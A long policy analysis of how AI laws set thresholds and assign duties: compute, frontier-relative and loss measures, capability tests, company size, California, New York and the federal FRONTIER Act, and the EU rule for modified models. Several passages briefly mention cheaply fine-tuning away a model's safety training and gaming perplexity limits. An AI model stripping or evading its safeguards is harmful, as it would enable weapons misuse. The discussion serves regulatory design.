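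The forecast doesn't directly measure a regulator's workload, because it includes Chinese models not offered in Europe and models that predate the duties, but leaves out modified versions that might count separately. Even so, 77 models would be about two for every member of the AI Office's safety team. Epoch AI's median projection for the American threshold of 10^26 is about 30 models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so adopting that threshold would postpone the problem by only a few years.

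The Commission can raise its threshold without new legislation. But the objection about efficiency is a reason to lower it, since dangerous abilities keep getting cheaper to train. No single threshold can satisfy both objections. Kumar and Manning suggest either excluding some models or making the duties lighter for the less risky ones while hiring more staff. Lighter duties seem better than exclusion when the risk is an attack that could kill a great many people, because a regulator that stops looking at cheap models may miss a dangerous one.

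### Distance from the frontier

A regulator could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would apply for three months at a time to any new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35, which a regulator could use to plan its staffing.

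The disadvantage is that a developer's duties would depend on how much compute its rivals use. On Epoch AI's estimates, the largest known training run before February 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the example model would have been well above it. When xAI then released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the example model would have fallen below it without becoming any safer.

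In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI by performance instead of compute. They include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art, which would cover a model that reached that level with little compute. They recommend a basic level of independent audit for all frontier AI and, for the companies closest to the state of the art, a stricter one in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them.

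A relative threshold makes sense for audits of this kind because auditors are scarce and people understand the dangers of the newest models least. It makes much less sense for safeguards. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, its developer should not be able to drop the safeguards just because other companies have released a more capable model.

### Prediction loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring models by how well they predict text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before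 each increase in capability.

Prediction loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that predicts better has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

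Loss has an advantage over compute because it measures the result of training instead of the effort. If a developer finds a way to train twice as efficiently, the improvement shows up in its loss but not in its compute figure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, making much the same point. A developer can also track loss during training and stop if it approaches a limit.

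*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity results are hard to compare across companies. They are not tied to tests that someone could act on, so nobody can say at what perplexity a model starts to give real help with a weapon. They leave out advances made after pretraining, the initial stage in which the model learns to predict text. No model could predict human writing perfectly, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

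Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' losses hard to compare. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and measuring the loss per character. But Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game this measure. They suggest that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. It would look weaker than it was when tested on ordinary text, because it would fail to predict words containing a Z. They still think a limit on perplexity would be good, although other ways of slowing AI development would be better.

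The largest problem with perplexity as a measure may be that it leaves out later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that when the perplexity of the underlying model stays the same, the capability of open-weight reasoning models rises about half as quickly as at the open-weight frontier overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

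In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes models capable, and that it would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This push towards reinforcement learning resembles the backfiring effect in Laufer and colleagues' game, because a rule about one kind of work encourages developers to shift their effort to another.

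Another drawback of basing legal duties on pretraining loss is that it doesn't reflect later training, when developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests. A version that refuses to discuss pathogens and a version that explains everything could share the same pretrained model, and so have the same pretraining loss.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the OpenAI proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the companies would stop at each limit until they had adequate safeguards. But a limit does little to constrain a company that can revise it and judge its own safeguards. A law could assign both decisions to someone else.

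### Testing for the danger itself

A capability threshold triggers a duty when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous. Suppose a regulator asks two groups of non-experts to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, one using the model and the other using only the internet. If experts judge 40% of the first group's plans workable and 10% of the second's, the model has raised the success rate by 30 percentage points. The law could require stronger safeguards whenever the increase is more than 10 points.

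A threshold based on test results tracks danger far better than one based on compute, and being small or cheap to train doesn't exempt a model from it. Bommasani and colleagues consider such thresholds promising for this reason. They add that outsiders can sometimes reproduce a test result, whereas checking a compute figure may require access to the developer's computing records.

The difficulty is deciding which tests to trust. With 50 people in each group, the difference between success rates of 20% and 10% would have a standard error of about seven points, so a test could easily put a model with a true effect near the 10-point line on the wrong side of it. The developer also has a reason to put little effort into testing, because a poorly designed test makes the model look safer. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that testing by the American and British government institutes could offer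 some guidance. Companies' own safety frameworks, which already set out levels of dangerous ability, could also become the basis for a common standard if independent auditors check the results.

A developer also can't know a model's final test results until the model is finished, though it can run preliminary tests during training. A duty to test can't depend on the result of the test, so a regulator still needs some other way to decide which models to examine.

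### Matching the measure to the duty

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to base a threshold on the law's purpose. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the threshold should depend on tests for the relevant abilities. If the concern is disruption because many people rely on one model, it should depend on how widely people use that model. They advise against relying on general measures of company size, and think that compute, if a law uses it at all, works best as an initial filter that identifies developers for closer review with little effort. Because the technology changes quickly, they also want regulators to be able to change both the measure and the cutoff.

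Applied to the measures above, this advice suggests the following division:

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Main weakness | Duties it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses efficient, distilled and specialised models | Notifying the regulator, documentation, testing |
| Distance from the frontier | When rivals' models are known | Moves when rivals release models | Independent audits, looking for new dangers |
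| Prediction loss | During pretraining | Ignores later training | Pausing a training run for tests |
| Dangerous-capability tests | During and after training | Depends on the quality of the test | Safeguards, security, limits on release |
| Number of users | After release | Developers of open-weight models may not know it | Monitoring, incident reporting |

The main reason to use compute only for the lighter duties is that mistakes then do less harm. If a harmless video generator crosses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its developer has to pay for some tests when the threshold triggers only testing, whereas everyone would be deprived of a useful model if it triggered a ban on publishing the weights. A regulator that requires only tests can also set the threshold low enough to catch most of the models that worry it.

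The developer of the example model would know before training that it would pass 10^25 FLOP, and would tell the regulator and plan its tests. The developer would have little more to do unless the finished model gave real help with weapons, in which case it would have to add safeguards, protect the weights from theft and perhaps not publish them. Article 55 of the EU AI Act is less graduated, because crossing the compute threshold triggers all of its duties at once, although how much mitigation a developer owes should still depend on the risks it finds.

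This filter would still miss a small biology model, so a regulator also needs the power to bring individual models below the threshold under the rules, as the Commission can. None of these measures is a good guide to how often a model gets a dose wrong. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP may well make fewer errors in hospital notes than one trained with 10^24, so duties that grew with compute could be heaviest for the model that is safest to use on the ward. The start-up's duties should depend instead on what its product does and how often it gets a dose wrong.

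## Setting duties by the size of the developer

A legislator can also assign duties according to the company instead of the model. This approach, called entity-based regulation, covers companies based on characteristics such as their annual spending on AI. Two developers with identical models could then have different duties because one is much bigger.

A law can focus on the company in its trigger (the condition that brings someone under the law), in the duties it imposes, or in both. For example, a law could cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is a test of the model, but require that company to vet its staff and guard its trade secrets, which are duties on how it runs its business.

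### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make the fullest case for a company-based trigger. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They propose the trigger only for the risks of the most advanced AI. They think five to ten American firms produce such AI.

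The argument starts from how quickly models change. A law that requires a safety report for every new model has to define "new", but developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. A broad definition would require a report after every small adjustment, while a narrow one could miss a large gain in ability. Measuring compute raises similar problems, such as whether to count failed training runs or the compute another model used to generate training data. A company's yearly spending changes more slowly, and legislators who aren't AI experts can understand it. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities they have found in any of their models. Companies might also have to report any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability, whether or not they call the result a new model.

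Setting duties by the size of the developer is a convincing way to organise disclosure. It helps less with safeguards, because someone still has to decide which of a developer's models are dangerous enough to need them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this difficulty remains, but don't want the law's coverage to depend on solving it.

A second premise is that much of the risk comes from a firm's practices across all its models. A spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system, and neither depends on the properties of a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that has both a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on dangerous, unpublished data. Each might pass a test on its own, but together they could pose a serious threat.

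They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product suddenly risky. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so drug law can concentrate on the product. The Hugging Face break-in supports the comparison with banks, since OpenAI's main failures were in how it isolated its tests and responded to warnings.

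The last premise is that large firms can bear the cost. Suppose a risk officer, an outside audit and regular security reviews cost $10 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 1% of a $1 billion AI budget but a third of a $30 million one. Exempting small firms helps them compete and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on frontier companies. But a company's ability to pay for a precaution doesn't show that the precaution is needed, so this premise can justify lighter duties for small firms only if their models are also less dangerous.

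A company might try to avoid a trigger based on AI spending by splitting that spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The trigger also largely avoids Bommasani and colleagues' objection to general measures of company size, because it would exclude a supermarket chain that has enormous sales but only rents a chatbot.

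### A small firm with a dangerous model

Suppose a biology start-up with 40 employees spends $30 million and uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model on pathogen genomes, and the model gives substantial help to someone who wants to make a virus more contagious. The start-up is far below the $1 billion trigger and below every compute threshold for heavier duties. Yet it has the most control over the danger, and an attack using its model would kill as many people as one using a large company's model.

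Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that company-based regulation may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, though they think it would still be necessary for the leading firms. They admit they have no very good answer for the other developers. A separate set of rules might work while only a manageable number of smaller firms had such models. If more firms had them, governments might consider strict limits on possessing powerful models, but these limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure.

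In a footnote, they allow for a trigger that would cover any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. They would use it cautiously, because people still disagree about what those abilities are and what would count as evidence of them. They also warn that developers would have a reason not to investigate their models if finding a danger made them subject to the law. A legislator could reduce this problem by basing the trigger on something a start-up knows before training, such as whether its data includes detailed information about dangerous pathogens. Including such data would trigger a duty to test the model, and the test result would determine the safeguards.

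A company's size is a good reason to vary some duties. A firm with 40 employees doesn't need a risk committee or a quarterly report on every internal project, but it does need to find out whether its model helps with weapons and restrict access if it does. Similarly, American drug law lets a small company get the fee for its first application waived but still requires it to show that its drug is safe and effective. A government institute could likewise test a small developer's model at public expense.

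### California and New York

California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, classifies developers by the compute used to train their models and by company revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates.

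Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and include their assessments of catastrophic risk in their release reports. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers.

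The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, as involving serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose given to one patient falls far outside that definition. The law's structure resembles a hybrid in which training one large model brings a company under rules about its conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step.

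New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. Amendments replaced this spending threshold with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue and made most of the duties similar to California's. But New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

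Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around safety frameworks in these three states' laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

A revenue threshold is easy to check against a company's accounts, but it measures a developer's sales rather than the capability of its models. A laboratory with rich investors and no products could train the most capable model in the world and remain in California's lower tier. New York's original test, which was based on spending on compute, would have covered it.

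### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a federal bill with an additional tier. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin's view that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". These are the tiers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also known as H.R. 9925:

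| Tier | Who is in it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | A public report with each new or substantially changed model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; a yearly outside audit; registration; quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use |
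| Very large | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation, with a report at least every six months |

Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it. AI spending includes training, modification, security and evaluation, and both money tests count a company's affiliates. The July text defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". A court that read this literally might exclude a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. The wording is probably a drafting slip, but such a gap would help a company divide its spending.

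The yearly audit covers whether a developer followed its framework, while the independent assessment covers whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a framework promises to test each model for help with biological weapons by asking it 20 questions. The auditor checks whether the developer asked them. The independent organisation has to judge whether 20 questions are enough and, if they aren't, recommend a better test. Federal officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks, including those of large developers outside the top tier.

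A very large developer would have to give its assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer would have 14 days to respond to each report, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The developer would choose its own assessor, which could encourage leniency. The bill would let the government revoke assessors' licences to discourage this, but it would also protect assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

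The strongest power in the bill applies to all three tiers. The Secretary could suspend a frontier developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

The hypothetical firms below illustrate how the size thresholds apply. Financial figures cover 36 months, and each firm earns and spends at a steady rate.

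| Firm | Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue | AI spending | FRONTIER Act | S.B. 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company | 10^27 | $9 billion | $15 billion | Very large | Large |
| Coding company | 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | $2.4 billion | Large | Frontier developer |
| Research laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | None | $12 billion | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Biology start-up | 10^24 | $10 million | $30 million | Outside | Outside |

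The chatbot company would owe every duty in the bill. The coding company would need a framework and a yearly outside audit. California's S.B. 53 doesn't require a framework from the coding company, because its revenue is only $100 million a year, and the law doesn't require a yearly outside audit from any developer. The federal revenue threshold is much lower than California's, at an average of about $17 million a year.

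The bill's treatment of the research laboratory is the most troubling result. The laboratory spends $4 billion a year and could easily pay an auditor, but it has no revenue, and the bill requires a developer to meet both the spending test and the revenue test. It therefore wouldn't need a framework, an audit, registration or quarterly summaries of internal risks. If it kept its models to itself, it wouldn't need to publish release reports either. It would have to report critical incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, though officials might know too little to see that they needed one. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the laboratory because it depends on spending alone. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test for developers that spend more than $1 billion.

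Even a release report from a developer in the lowest tier might contain very little about danger. The report must include the results of assessments that the developer carried out under its safety framework, but the bill doesn't require a developer in this tier to have a framework or carry out those assessments.

The biology start-up would have no duties under the bill, and federal officials couldn't change that. They could raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them, and unlike the European Commission, they couldn't designate a particular model. If dangerous abilities became cheaper to train, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the thresholds.

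LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the thresholds and duties may change.

### What the states could still require

The bill would also limit state law through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. OpenAI had proposed something similar in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes OpenAI's plan as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

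An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have put a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not on laws about their use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

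States would lose much of their power to write duties for AI developers. They could still enforce general laws that don't single out developers, regulate the organisations and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also sue developers that broke the federal rules.

This roughly reproduces the EU's separation of model duties from use duties, with the federal government responsible for the first and the states for most of the second. In the wrong-dose case, a state could require hospitals to have a pharmacist confirm unusual doses and to report errors that AI products cause. The bill might block a special reporting rule for the start-up. It counts anyone who trains or owns a model as a developer, which arguably includes a firm that fine-tunes one, and its wording on incident reports covers safety incidents involving any AI model,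 however small the harm.

The effect on the biology start-up is even less clear. The clause mentions developers in general, so it might stop a state from making the start-up disclose its weapons tests, even though federal law would require nothing of it. The state could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, and that the start-up doesn't have a frontier model. Congress would do better to say plainly that states may regulate developers below the federal thresholds.

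A state could apparently still require developers to add safeguards or hold back a release, because those duties aren't among the three areas. But the bill's list of what states may do protects rules on use only if those rules put no duties on developers over training or release. Developers would probably argue that states therefore can't impose such duties.

Critics of the June draft objected to preemption in principle. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The objection is strong when a state wants stricter rules than Congress does, but weaker when the federal rules are stricter, as with the independent assessments. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI, welcomed the July bill's narrower preemption and its auditing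 rules in a statement that Capitol Releases published. ARI, an advocacy group, complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The July bill could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. If the clause displaced S.B. 53 immediately, as the bill's sponsors appear to intend, a developer that must now publish and follow a framework in California could have no such duty during that year. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one replaced it.

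## When modifying a model makes someone responsible for it

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer arguably includes any firm that fine-tunes someone else's model. Treating every such firm as a developer would give thousands of small firms duties they couldn't perform, but exempting them all would let people strip out a model's safeguards without being held responsible for the result. The European Commission has tried to avoid both problems by assigning responsibility based mostly on how much computing power the modifier used.

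### Using, configuring and modifying

A hospital that dictates its notes into the start-up's product is using a model. The hospital configures the product when it changes a setting the start-up provided, such as the dose above which the product requires confirmation. The start-up modifies the model when it trains the model further on clinical records, because this changes the model's parameters. If the change is large enough, the law may treat the result as a new model with a new provider.

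Engineers can't settle when an altered model becomes a distinct one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, found "no objective and meaningful choice" of that point.

The difference between configuring and modifying can also be a poor guide to risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a program for ranking job applicants. The retailer's HR department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's interface. This changes no code or training data, but it may change the program's risks. If the department instead regularly retrains the program on the latest twelve months of applications, it has modified the program in the technical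 sense, but the work is close to routine maintenance.

For high-risk systems, the test under the EU AI Act is whether there has been a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that this is a change the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the rules before sale). The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. CERRE thinks the retailer would probably make a substantial modification if it fed in attendance data, added video analysis and started judging existing staff for promotion. A provider can make it less likely that its customers' changes count as substantial by anticipating more of them in its initial assessment.

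A company can also become responsible for a system without altering the model inside it. In another of CERRE's cases, a company turns a general-purpose chatbot into a recruiting tool by writing a prompt that makes it rank CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff use an ordinary office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates. If so, many employers would become providers without intending to.

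CERRE's hardest case involves a hospital with four connected AI products from different vendors. One estimates how risky an operation will be, and a ward alarm uses that estimate to set how closely it monitors each patient. The first product's vendor recalibrates it on newer data in an update planned and declared in advance. Its estimates for elderly patients improve, but the alarm now receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on, and may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Neither product on its own has undergone a substantial modification. A sensible rule would make whoever connects the products retest them together after an update, because the vendors can't see the whole system.

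### The Commission's one-third test

The Act recognises that someone can modify a general-purpose model into a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

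The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. If the modifier retrains all the parameters, their number cancels out, and the modifier crosses the threshold when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the start-up would have to train on more than 5 trillion, or five billion hospital notes of 1,000 tokens each.

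Developers often keep their training compute secret, and it isn't on the list of facts they must give to firms that build on their models. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with the Act's own thresholds:

| Original model | Line if its compute is known | Fallback line | Duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary, for the modification only |
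| Systemic risk, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) | All the duties for models with systemic risk |

In both rows, the fallback threshold is stricter. A start-up that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the larger model would cross the threshold only if it didn't know how much compute was used to train the original. The start-up would then take on legal duties because the developer kept that figure secret, so firms planning heavy modifications should get the figure into their contracts.

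The duties for ordinary models are light. The modifier adds its changes and new data sources to the existing documentation, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it used. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a modifier to tell the original developer what it has learned about the model's faults.

The duties for models with systemic risk are much heavier. The Commission presumes that the modified model also carries systemic risk, so the modifier has to notify the Commission and carry out all the Article 55 duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the risk. That is fair, but the modifier may not have seen the original training, and Article 53 guarantees it only the information that developers give to every customer.

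The test applies only to someone who is separate from the original developer and not acting on its behalf. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's own service may not count as a modifier. The developer may keep the modified weights on its servers, and the guidelines treat control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model. A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model, if it builds the model into a product sold in the EU even though the model's foreign developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market.

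Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules apply straight away to a third party that significantly changes such a model, at least for its own modification. The third party could therefore have duties that the original developer doesn't yet have.

The earlier draft of the rule described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* was much stricter, with a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP regardless of the original model's size. The final version is so lenient that the Commission acknowledges few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

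The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can update or withdraw the guidelines in response to court rulings, new technology or its experience of enforcement, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). In April 2026, the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page still presented the 2025 version and mentioned no revision of this rule. Separate guidelines on substantial modification of high-risk systems were still to come in June, according to CERRE.

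### A small change with a large effect

If the start-up builds its notes product on the model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it becomes the model's provider if its own training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning that takes 1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/33 of that threshold. The same fine-tuning would have used roughly 100 times the fixed threshold in the Commission's draft.

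A 1% change to a model can matter a great deal. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues studied cheap ways of improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it, teaching it to use tools or having it choose among several answers. They measured each improvement by the extra training compute needed to match it. Williams and colleagues report that most of the techniques raised a model's test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have.

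On those figures, a modification that uses little compute could make the example model perform as though its developer had trained it with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, at least on the tasks that the technique helps with. A modifier that reaches the Commission's threshold through ordinary further training has raised total training compute by only a third. The criterion can therefore cover that modifier but not one whose technique has the effect of a fivefold increase in compute.

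The 2023 figures come from older models and particular benchmarks. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, which probably leaves less for a modifier to gain, so the ratio could be very different for a current model. But the basic mismatch doesn't depend on the exact ratio, because some of the techniques, such as better prompts and tools, use no training compute.

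Removing safeguards is an even clearer problem for a test based on compute. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers undid a model's safety training at low cost while leaving most of its abilities intact. If someone did this to the example model, the compute criterion would not cover the change, even if the model then explained how to make a biological weapon.

The Commission's full test could still cover this modifier, since removing the refusals may significantly change the model's systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the compute figure is only indicative and each case is to be assessed individually. But the Commission's questions and answers tell companies that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this would have some reason to complain if the Commission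 later applied the broader test. The guidelines would be better if they listed the removal of safeguards as a second indicator.

Modifications can also add up across companies. If five companies in turn each add training worth 20% of the original compute, they double the total without any one of them meeting the indicative criterion. In the earlier example of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a different company might add the further 2 × 10^24. The total would then pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the second company would have added only 22%, so the indicative criterion wouldn't make it a provider, and the first company would never have trained a model above the threshold. The Commission could use its broader test here too, but otherwise nobody would clearly have the Article 55 duties.

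### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring how differently the modified model behaves from the original. A tester can compare the two models' abilities across many kinds of task, or compare their answers to the same individual questions. The second comparison can reveal changes that average scores hide. For example, a modified model could get the dose right for as many patients as before but get it wrong for different ones. Compute and the amount of new data would serve as quicker and cheaper proxies, once researchers had checked that they predict changes in behaviour.

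A sample audit in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) shows why this might be worth the effort. After fine-tuning, the share of medical cases in which a model recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A change that large could be dangerous in a hospital, and it could not be detected from how much compute the modifier used.

Measuring behaviour is expensive, however, and someone still has to decide how much change is too much. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave that threshold to policymakers. They also doubt that researchers will soon be able to guarantee in advance a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, so a developer can't promise its customers that small modifications are safe. The most practical compromise may be for modifiers to run a short standard test of refusals and a few dangerous abilities before and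 after fine-tuning. A full evaluation would follow only if the results changed.

### California's rule for derivative models

Under S.B. 1047, the bill vetoed in California, someone who fine-tuned a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train would have become a developer in their own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. The cost condition would have made little difference at first. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $42 million, which is already well above $10 million.

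For a model just above the bill's threshold, California's fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is about 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's third. The two rules diverge for larger models. If the original model took 10^27 FLOP to train, a modifier would become responsible at 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's test but at 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original, under S.B. 1047. The fixed limit fits better with the idea that a large amount of new training deserves a regulator's attention whatever the model's size. But the 1% fine-tuning that can remove a model's refusals would usually fall below that limit.

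The more important difference is in how the two treat modifications below the threshold. S.B. 1047 called a model modified in this way a "covered model derivative", a term that also included unmodified copies and models combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm from these derivatives as well as from the model itself. If an attacker cheaply fine-tuned away the model's refusals, a court could ask whether the developer should have prepared for that. The Commission's guidelines contain no equivalent rule, although the developer's duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risks could arguably cover foreseeable modifications.

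This closed the gap, but it would have burdened developers that publish their weights with a duty concerning copies they could neither see nor recall. The bill required only reasonable care, but a cautious developer might still have decided that it was safest not to publish.

### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches. A government can regulate modifiers directly, make original developers deal with the modifications they can foresee, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation.

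Regulating modifiers directly lets an authority act against the company that made a model more dangerous, without going through the original developer. It also lets well-meaning modifiers know what they have to do. A modifier might not need to repeat the developer's work if the developer has made a documented argument that its model is safe within certain limits (a "safety case"). The modifier could then show that its version stays within those limits.

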